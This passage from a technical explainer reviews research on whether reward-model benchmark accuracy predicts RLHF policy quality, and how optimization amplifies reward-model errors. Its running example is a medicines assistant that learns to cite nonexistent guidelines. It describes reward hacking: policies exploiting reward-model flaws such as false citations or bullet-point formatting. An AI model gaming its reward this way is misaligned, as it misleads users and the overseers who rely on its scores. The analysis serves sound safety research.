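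Malik and colleagues then trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Low-scoring reward models tended to produce weaker policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged near 60. A reward model with a top score could still produce a weak policy if its base model didn't match the policy's. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then declined would not show up in their figures.

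Frick and colleagues used nine popular reward models to score 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and the scores determined which response in a pair counted as better. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's pairs by direct preference optimization, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena, where users compared their responses and cast 12,190 votes. Accuracy on the human comparisons best predicted how the policies ranked, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's score in its weaker categories predicted the ranking slightly better than its average did, with a correlation of up to 0.80, perhaps because a policy learns to exploit the category its reward model judges worst.

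These policies learned only from responses that the starting model had already written, so training could not search for the reward model's errors by generating new responses, as reinforcement learning does. Frick and colleagues warn that other algorithms may need reward models with different properties. Their result is better evidence about using a reward model to select training data than about using one in reinforcement learning.

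They also found that scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. One possible reason is that developers had begun to tune their reward models to that benchmark. Malik and colleagues also saw a hint of this when they found that scores on the old and new benchmarks agreed less closely for other teams' reward models than for their own.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

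A different Wen from the one who studied misled evaluators tried to isolate the effect of accuracy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same data but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model took a turn as the "true" judge while the other nine served as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

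$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average score from the true judge, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimized against the copy, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimized against the true judge. If training on the true judge raises the average score from 2 to 6 and training on the copy raises it from 2 to 5, training on the copy achieves 75 percent of the gain from training on the true judge.

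The rank correlation between accuracy and this measure was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. Copies with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Accuracy was probably a better predictor in this experiment than it would be in real training, because random label flips do not create a shared bias, such as a preference for confident answers, that a policy can learn to exploit.

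Wen and colleagues also found that, for the same labelling budget, an accuracy test was more informative with more responses per prompt. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test compared very good responses with middling ones, whereas comparisons of middling with poor responses were more useful for best-of-N. PPO optimizes more strongly, so the policy soon produces mostly good responses, and the reward model has to distinguish among them.

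### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow if the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The relevant quantity is the reward variance, $\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}[r(x,y)]$, which is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt. The minimum training time in the proof is proportional to the variance to the power $-1/3$, so dividing the variance by 1,000 raises that minimum tenfold.

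Suppose a policy responds to a prompt with a good answer about half the time, a mediocre one about half the time, and gibberish once in a million attempts. Two reward models score the three responses as follows.

| | Good | Mediocre | Gibberish | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 | −1.00 | 3 of 3 | 0.0001 |
| Reward model 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

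Reward model 1 is perfectly accurate, but almost all of its score range separates gibberish from real answers. Reward model 2 wrongly scores gibberish above the mediocre answer, but this hardly matters because the policy almost never writes gibberish. In the simplest form of training, with no KL penalty, the policy shifts towards the good answer at a speed proportional to the gap between the good and mediocre scores. That gap is 0.02 for the first model and 1 for the second, so raising the share of good answers from 50 to 90 percent takes 50 times as long with the more accurate model. Dividing by the spread of scores within each group would remove most of this difference, but would also magnify noise.

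The paper tested the idea on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using another reward model as a proxy for true quality. One of the training rewards kept the true rankings but reduced the differences between scores, and it raised true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Across six reward models, the gain in true quality after one pass through the prompts correlated 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, partly because the experiment included a reward designed to be accurate but to improve quality slowly.

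High variance doesn't guarantee quality either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match. Accuracy also becomes more important as training continues, because the gains in true quality from an imperfect reward eventually level off and may reverse.

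In the same experiments, a reward model trained only on an existing dataset was right on 76 percent of held-out comparisons from that dataset, but on only 59 percent of comparisons between the policy's own responses. Another, trained only on the policy's responses, was right on 63 percent of the dataset's comparisons and 66 percent of the policy's. A developer who tested only on the dataset would have chosen the first model, but reward models that were accurate only on the dataset's responses were poor training signals and tended to cause reward hacking.

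Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent advantage in testing on responses from the policy to be trained. This may be because they made their reward models by flipping labels at random, which probably lowers accuracy on all kinds of response together. Training on different kinds of response can instead raise accuracy on one kind and lower it on another. Real reward models differ in their training data, so testing on the policy's own responses is the safer choice.

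The gap between two responses' scores should also reflect how likely the higher-scoring response is to be better. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that benchmarks neglect this calibration and that this may help explain why their scores predict training outcomes poorly. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) measured calibration for reward models from *RewardBench 2*. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too, but not always, so a developer needs to check both.

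### Which errors matter?

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but the harm from each one depends on the policy. In Shang and colleagues' simplified model, training generally makes a response more likely only if its score is above the policy's current average. A wrong score below that average is therefore usually harmless, unless it belongs to the best response. Overrating a poor response can do harm even if the best response still scores higher, because the policy may settle on the poor one for a long time.

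Some errors in a reward model speed up learning. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a mediocre one had 0.8, and all the others had −1. The policy started out more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. It first concentrated on the mediocre response and stalled when trained on the true rewards. When the researchers falsely scored that response −1, the policy moved directly to the best one.

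Their harm-aware accuracy applies the theory to ordinary comparisons. Let $r^+$ be the score of the preferred response, $r^-$ the highest score among the rejected ones, and $\bar V$ the average score of the policy's own responses to the prompt. Ordinary accuracy requires $r^- < r^+$. Harm-aware accuracy requires only

$$r^- < \max(r^+, \bar V)$$

Suppose the policy's responses have an average reward of 1.5, and the reward model gives 0.4 to the preferred response and 0.9 to the rejected one. This is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy, because training would probably make both responses less likely. If the rejected response scored 2.0, it would be an error under both measures. Harm-aware accuracy can be too lenient, though, because if the preferred response was the best the policy could write, a score of 0.4 would teach the policy to avoid it.

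Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models. Harm-aware accuracy usually helped pick a better reward model, but in the main experiments no version of the measure reached a rank correlation of 0.4 with the gain in quality, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to responses that the policy was likely to write did not consistently help.

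### The right choice for the wrong reason

Two reward models can also make equally accurate choices for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose language model, with RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge responses. The two models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on three benchmarks, including *RewardBench 2* and the human votes from Preference Proxy Evaluations. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on independent tests the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving while the other policy's average score collapsed.

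Both reward models write an explanation before they choose an answer, so Lai and colleagues could examine the reasons for each choice. In their illustration, someone says they froze during a presentation. A reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but its explanation is that the sympathetic answer uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgements could learn to add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

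Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote a reference explanation for each comparison and checked whether the reward model's explanation matched it. On *RewardBench 2*, 37 percent of RRM-32B's correct choices came with an explanation that failed the check, compared with 20 percent for Qwen3-14B. Across seven reward models, label accuracy correlated 0.22 to 0.38 with the trained policies' average results, depending on the benchmark. The share of comparisons with both a correct choice and a matching explanation correlated 0.92 to 0.96 with those results.

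That contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. When one benchmark's correlations are recalculated without it, using the published averages for the other six reward models, the correlation for label accuracy rises from 0.37 to 0.81, while the correlation for the stricter measure falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Label accuracy therefore predicted the differences among those six closely related models, all based on Qwen3, fairly well. But it did not predict the collapse, which a developer would most want to foresee.

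Checking explanations looks promising, but even within this small group, the soundness of a judge's explanations was only loosely related to the resulting policy's score. Training the 14-billion-parameter judge only to choose correctly raised the share of its correct choices that had unsound explanations from 40 to 47 percent on one benchmark, yet the resulting policy scored 59.4 on average, slightly above the 59.1 for the policy trained with the untrained judge. A written explanation may also differ from what determined the choice, and reward models that output only a number cannot be checked this way.

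### How few cases the correlations rest on

A large benchmark can score each reward model precisely but provide little evidence of how those scores relate to training. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. A language model wrote one response to satisfy that user's criteria and another to avoid them. Human raters gave both high marks for general quality but very different marks for meeting the user's criteria. The best reward model chose correctly about 76 percent of the time in its strongest category.

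Ma and colleagues call accuracy on their benchmark "a faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer a policy, based on six reward models and one policy with half a billion parameters. The rank correlations were 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, higher than for the two older benchmarks they compared. With only six reward models, however, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Their narrow confidence intervals reflect uncertainty about each reward model's accuracy on roughly 1,000 comparisons, not the uncertainty from testing so few reward models.

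The table shows how much evidence lies behind each result.

| Study | Reward models | Starting policies | Optimization | Who or what judged the results | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | 1 | Best-of-16 | Standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | 1 | PPO | Standard tests | Results level off among decent reward models |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | 1 | Direct preference optimization | People | 0.77 |
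| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 1 | Best-of-N; PPO | Another reward model | 0.75; 0.61 (ranks) |
| *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (first experiment) | 6 | 1 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | −0.28 on the policy's responses; −0.51 on the dataset's |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | 4 | Reinforcement learning | Another reward model | Below 0.4, sometimes negative (ranks) |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | 1 | Reinforcement learning | Standard tests | 0.22 to 0.38 |
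| Ma and colleagues | 6 | 1 | Best-of-16; PPO | A language model | 0.26; 0.37 (ranks) |

Only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained policies. With nine reward models, a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also compared at least 74 combinations of measure and category. If none were related to the outcome, we would still expect three or four to show a correlation stronger than 0.67, positive or negative. Accuracy predicted the outcome well across many categories, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, but the strength of the correlation is very uncertain.

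The best-of-N result from 113 reward models is much firmer, though many of those models were variants trained by the same team. The policies in all these experiments had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that leading developers train.

### Choosing a reward model and approving one

A correlation can help a developer choose among reward models, but it cannot show that any of them is good enough. If every trained policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment had scored 100 points lower, the correlation would still have been 0.77, even though training against any of the reward models would have made the policy worse.

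The starting model scored 1178 on Chatbot Arena's scale. The best of the nine trained policies scored 1216, which means that people would prefer it to the starting model about 55 percent of the time. But four of the policies scored between 1172 and 1176, no better than the starting model, even though all nine reward models were popular and had good scores on the original RewardBench. Before approving a reward model, a developer needs to know how much improvement to expect and how much the project requires, and a ranking doesn't provide either figure.

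Benchmarks still have advantages. A developer can score thousands of stored responses for a tiny fraction of the cost of training a policy and having people judge it. Everyone can run the same test, so a team can compare its reward model with a hundred others. A very low score is also a good reason to reject a reward model, since the weakest ones in Malik and colleagues' experiment produced weaker policies. Accuracy is useful even when it doesn't speed up learning. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given level of true quality at a lower KL divergence from the starting policy.

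Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks suit rewards built for a specific purpose, because organizations want different things from their models. He shows that a general ranking can overlook good candidates. On difficult translations from English into Chinese, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better version 86 percent of the time, against 80 percent for GPT-4o. A benchmark from the field where the reward will be used may therefore help, although the evidence is limited. For counselling conversations, *PRMB* (2026) reports that its own specialized benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for *RewardBench 2*. It measured those results by how closely the selected responses resembled real counsellors' replies.

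Another option is to predict the trained policy directly. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, do this with policies that developers have already trained on other rewards. Suppose the new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, $r = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and that all the policies use the same $\beta$. Since the best policy for each reward multiplies the reference probabilities by $e^{r_i/\beta}$, the best policy for the new reward is

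$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \prod_i \left(\frac{\pi_i(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{w_i}$$

The developer can estimate the weights from samples and examine the predicted policy without further training. But a new reward model may have an error that none of the old ones has. No weighted sum of the old rewards would reproduce that error, so the predicted policy could fail to show the fault the developer is looking for.

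A good benchmark score therefore justifies shortlisting a reward model. For the medicines assistant, the developer should next sample several responses to each of its own prompts from the reference policy and have pharmacists rank them. The developer should check accuracy on the worst group of prompts as carefully as average accuracy. The same responses can be used to check whether the reward model's scores are too close together to provide much training signal and whether its confidence matches the pharmacists' choices.

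Good results on these tests would support using the reward model to pick the best of four answers to similar prompts. In the planned reinforcement-learning run, they would support using it only for the early steps.

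## What happens to a reward model's errors under optimization?

Training makes high-scoring responses more common, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. Once the policy has made most of the easy improvements, a growing share of the score it can still gain comes from overrated responses.

The tests set the validation domain, and it does not change as the policy trains. A few hundred steps into a run, the policy may have moved well outside that domain and may regularly write something it used to write once in 10,000 times.

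### A flaw in one response in 10,000

Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the medicines assistant's reference policy cites a guideline that doesn't exist. The false citation adds nothing to the answer, but the reward model scores these responses 1 point higher than the rest, all else being equal.

The developer asks pharmacists to check 2,000 random responses. Each response has a 0.9999 chance of being free of the flaw, so the chance that the pharmacists never see it is $0.9999^{2000}$, or about 0.82. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once, they would need to check about 30,000 responses.

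Now let the KL coefficient $\beta$ be 0.1. By the $e^{r/\beta}$ rule from the earlier example, one extra point multiplies the flawed responses' probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, before rescaling. Their new share is

$$q = \frac{0.0001 \times 22{,}026}{0.0001 \times 22{,}026 + 0.9999} = \frac{2.2026}{3.2025} \approx 0.69$$

The policy has gone from one false citation in 10,000 responses to about 69 in 100. The KL divergence compares the new shares of flawed and ordinary responses with the old ones:

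$$0.688 \ln\frac{0.688}{0.0001} + 0.312 \ln\frac{0.312}{0.9999} \approx 6.08 - 0.36 \approx 5.7 \text{ nats}$$

The average score has risen by 0.69 points although the answers are no better. The result depends very strongly on the coefficient.

| KL coefficient $\beta$ | Share of responses with the flaw | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 |
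| 0.05 | 99.998% | 9.2 |

The planned run for the medicines assistant had a budget of 10 nats. A policy that cites a false guideline in every response is $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2 nats, from the reference policy, so the budget would allow it.

These figures describe the best possible policy for the objective, and a real run may stop well before reaching it. A run also can't reinforce the flaw until it appears in a response, but with 4,096 responses per round, as in *Step 3.5 Flash*, the chance of that happening in the first round is about one in three. A large training run is therefore much more likely to turn up rare errors than the pharmacists' test was.

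### How true quality rises and falls

Measuring overoptimization directly requires judgements of true quality at many stages of optimization, which are expensive to collect from people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher score from this "gold" model as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90 percent of these labels, then optimized GPT-3 policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

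The gold score first rose and then fell. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $R$ the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues fitted a different form of curve to each optimization method. The table gives the curves, with the coefficients renamed $a$ and $b$, and their peaks, derived by calculus. The values of $a$ and $b$ also differ between methods.

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
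|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | $R = d\,(a - b\,d)$ | $R = d\,(a - b \ln d)$ |
| Distance at the peak | $d = a/(2b)$ | $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $a^2/(4b)$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | About 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

In both curves, $a$ describes the early improvement and $b$ how quickly errors overtake it. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-N peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which means choosing from about 150 responses. The gain at that point is 1 point, and it would fall to zero at 16 nats.

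Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve using results up to N = 1,000. When they extended the experiment to N = 60,000, the curve predicted the new results well. They are less sure of the reinforcement-learning curve near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell, because $b$ shrank steadily as parameter count grew. More data also helped, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same ones four times made no difference.

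Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimization because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" shows which answers a small reward model picked for the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored higher than the sponge but which had a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole. The gold model, which stood in for the truth, also made mistakes, since it scored the pothole answer 0.55, higher than the sponge.

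Random noise alone would not explain the fall. Suppose a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. If the score rises by $s$, true quality rises on average by

$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

With equal variances, half of each gain in score is real. The policy improves less than its score does, but more optimization never makes it worse. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so their reward models' errors must have followed a different pattern. They attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

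### What later tests found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same rise and fall in methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization.

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth and fitted reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each, they found the value of N, up to 8,192, at which the true score peaked. The gain at the peak grew roughly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

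This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only 40 percent. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but it does not settle the exact formula, because $\ln M$ fitted the smallest model's results almost equally well. The trend persisted when random noise changed about a third of the labels.

Aouad and colleagues also derive a limit on the gain from a simplified model. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from one bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that nobody knows the rewards when choosing which responses to compare. If a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and $K$ is the KL budget, then

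$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so once $K$ exceeds $\ln(1+2pM)$, a larger budget cannot raise the limit but can still increase the harm from errors. Ten times as many comparisons raise the largest useful budget by at most $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. A developer would therefore need far more than twice the data to justify doubling a KL budget from 5 to 10 nats. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or with a trained policy.

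A reward model that reasons before judging can still be overoptimized. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges that compared two stories at a time. They treated the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter judge as the truth. This judge was fitted to Reddit votes and agreed with them on 79 percent of held-out pairs. In one run, they trained the policy against a 4-billion-parameter judge that they had trained to reason before choosing. The policy's Elo rating, as measured by the 32-billion-parameter judge, climbed to 803, then fell to 501 by step 460.

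At that step, a policy trained against the same judge without its special training had a rating of 542. The trained judge was right on 83 percent of test pairs and the untrained one on only 60 percent, but by then the trained judge had produced the worse policy. Its policy had been better earlier, so which judge produces the better policy depends on when the run stops.

Raychev and colleagues also found that judges that answered immediately usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned first, even though the immediate judges were less accurate. The two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. A smaller check that used another model as the ground truth was inconclusive.

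All three experiments with a stand-in judge leave out errors that people and the reward model share, such as overrating confident answers.

### What does KL divergence measure?

The curves and limits above use KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. For best-of-N, researchers usually calculate it with the formula

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

To derive this, let $u$ be the fraction of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. A random response is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of N multiplies the probability near $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the chosen responses. The average of $\ln u$ for the best of N is $-1/N$, so the KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$.

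This derivation assumes that there are no ties and that each individual response is very unlikely. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula gives only an upper bound. Their simplest example has two equally likely responses. The divergence cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the policy always chooses the better response, but the formula keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate when N² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. This condition usually holds for long answers but often fails for short ones, such as "Yes".

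The false-citation example also violates the formula's assumptions, because many responses have the same score. Best-of-N would select a flawed response 69 percent of the time when N is about 11,600. For that N, the formula gives a divergence of 8.4 nats, but the true value is 5.7.

Even an exact KL divergence is a poor measure of how dangerous a policy's new responses are. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so 5 nats from one method is not equivalent to 5 nats from the other. The KL of best-of-N grows with the logarithm of N, while in their reinforcement-learning runs it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked more alike at equal reward-model scores.

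Policies trained with the same method can also have similar KL but different degrees of overoptimization. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied training that rewards a policy for varied output instead of for staying near the reference policy. KL rose steadily without an immediate collapse in language models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, but similar KL values came with severe overoptimization in a model with 2.8 billion.

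One reason is that a policy's KL can come from harmless changes, such as a new style of greeting, or from a small change that matters a great deal. Small but important changes are especially hard to see in an average. Suppose a policy always cites a false guideline on 1 percent of prompts and behaves exactly like the reference policy on the rest. If its KL is 9.2 nats on the affected prompts, its average KL is only 0.09 nats. Developers should therefore look at the prompts with the highest KL as well as the average. They should also state whether they measure KL per response or per token, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

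A KL budget only weakly limits how common a flaw can become. To guarantee that a flaw initially present in one of every 10,000 responses stays below 1 percent, the developer would need a budget of less than 0.04 nats, which would leave little room for any improvement.

A KL penalty may not make a given amount of optimization safer. In Gao and colleagues' runs, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that the result could depend on their training settings.

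### From a small average error to a large loss

Theorists measure the harm from a wrong reward as regret, the gap in true reward between a policy and the best available one. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a sufficiently small average test error guarantees low regret, but how small it has to be depends on which responses the data contain. For any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model to have an error that low and still produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

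These worst-case results show that a bad reward model can pass validation, but not how often ordinary training produces one. In the false citation example, the reward model is wrong by 1 point on one response in 10,000, so its average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.0001 points. After optimization, the average error is 0.69 points.

Coverage connects the two figures. It describes how well the data on which a developer measures the error represent what the policy will write. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a bound that uses it. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's score and $r^*$ the true reward. Then

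$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}[\hat r - r^*]\,\big| \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}, \qquad C^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\!\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{policy}}}{p_{\text{data}}}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The left side is the reward model's average error on the new policy's responses. The square root on the right is its typical error on the data, weighted toward large errors. The coefficient $C$ is 1 if the policy has the same distribution of responses as the data, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that are rare in the data.

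In the false-citation example, the mean squared error is 0.0001, so its square root is 0.01. The policy writes flawed responses about 6,900 times as often as before, and $C$ is 68.8. The bound is $68.8 \times 0.01$, or 0.69, which equals the actual error. So the bound can be exact, and a developer who knew $C$ and the mean squared error could have seen that the error might be this large.

But a developer would not know them. Tang and colleagues point out that the squared error cannot be measured directly from preference labels, because nobody observes the true reward. Even if the pharmacists could score each response perfectly, 82 percent of tests with 2,000 responses would include no false citations. In those tests, the measured error would be zero, and the bound would wrongly imply that the reward model had no error.

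The coefficient $C$ is also hard to estimate before training, because the developer has only the reference policy's responses, and the rare ones that matter most will probably be missing from the sample. After training, the developer can sample the new policy's responses and compare their probabilities under the two policies. If the prompts stay the same, $C$ is at least $e^{K/2}$ at a KL divergence of $K$ nats, which is at least 148 at 10 nats. To guarantee an average error below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 at 10 nats, the developer would need a typical error below 0.0007 on the data, far lower than any test of human preferences could show.

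Best-of-N has a similar bound. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, assume that rewards have a known maximum and that the reward model's largest error on any response is finite. Part of their limit on regret shrinks as N grows. The other part is the largest error multiplied by

$$\sqrt{C_1} + \sqrt{C_2}$$

where $1/C_1$ is the probability that the reference policy writes a response that the reward model rates highest, and $1/C_2$ the probability that it writes a truly best one. For the false citation, $C_1$ is 10,000 and the largest error is 1, so the bound on regret is over 100 points. If true rewards range only from 0 to 1, regret can never exceed 1, and the bound says nothing.

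The theory suggests choosing among the N responses at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely, instead of always keeping the highest-scoring one. Aminian and colleagues tried this with a small language model and a weak reward model, using another language model's judgement as the measure of true quality. At large N, quality fell under ordinary best-of-N and fell less under the random version.

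### When a few errors are enormous

The false citation earned one extra point. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that much larger errors can defeat a KL penalty altogether. Their result depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, their frequency falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

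Suppose that reward model errors above $t$ points have probability $1/t^3$ under the reference policy, which is a heavy tail. An error above 1,000 then occurs in one response in a billion. A policy that writes such a response one time in 1,000 gains at least a point on average, at a KL divergence from the reference policy of only 0.013 nats. A policy that writes a response with an error above a million one time in a million gains the same point at only 0.00003 nats. With even rarer and larger errors, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence. It otherwise behaves like the reference policy, so its true quality hardly changes.

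With a light tail, where errors above $t$ have probability $e^{-t}$, both strategies have a KL divergence of about 1 nat, and the penalty works as intended. Kwa and colleagues proved that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit if errors and true quality are both light-tailed and unrelated to each other, and true quality has no upper limit.

Both conditions on the errors matter. Suppose a reward model judges very good and very bad answers perfectly but is noisy about middling ones. Suppose also that its errors have a light tail and average zero at every level of quality. Strong optimization will still select middling answers that score too high by chance, because those answers have the largest errors, and quality will stop improving.

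Kwa and colleagues tested the tails of two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 short texts from a chatbot, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found 1 percent of the time would be 13 nats from the chatbot and gain less than 0.03 points. But a sample of 16,000 contains few examples of anything rarer than one in 10,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

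Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, which may seem odd if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those experiments were probably related to quality, so that responses with large errors also tended to be bad. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

Capping the scores removes the danger of enormous errors. It doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimization, since an error of just one point was enough for the false citation to dominate. A cap also hides extreme values that are real. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a system that trades shares needs to take very large losses into account.

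### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Some researchers have tried to compare two reward functions directly, without training a policy on either. Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced a measure called EPIC in 2020, and Joar Skalse and colleagues introduced a family of measures called STARC in 2023. Two reward functions can assign different values and still rank policies the same way, for example if one is twice the other. Both methods remove differences of this kind, then measure what remains. Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a small distance guarantees that a policy optimized for one reward does fairly well on the other.

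That is the guarantee a developer wants, but calculating the distance requires the true reward, which nobody can write down for helpfulness. The measures are still useful when the true reward is known, as in the earlier test with labels generated from a rule. They can also measure how much two reward models differ, although two similar models may share an error.

### Which assumptions can a developer check?

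| Result | What it assumes | What a developer can do before training |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage bound (Tang and colleagues) | The data include everything the policy might write, and the developer knows the error on them | Compare the prompts; measure error only on responses that people have judged |
| Best-of-N bound (Aminian and colleagues) | Rewards have a maximum, and the developer knows the largest error | Cap the scores; no test can establish the largest error |
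| Light tails make a KL penalty work (Kwa and colleagues) | Errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality | Cap the scores; check whether errors vary with quality on judged responses |
| Limit on the gain from data (Aouad and colleagues) | True rewards are independent and follow a bell curve | Look at the spread of expert ratings, as a rough check |
| EPIC and STARC distances | The true reward is known | Use them only with a known rule or a stand-in |

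The developer can make some of these assumptions true by design, chiefly by capping scores and choosing prompts. Others can be disproved. For instance, if the developer finds from pharmacists' ratings that the reward model is much noisier about middling answers, the reassuring result about light tails does not apply. The assumptions about rare responses are the most important and also the hardest to check, because no random sample of practical size contains enough of those responses.

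### Keeping training inside the data

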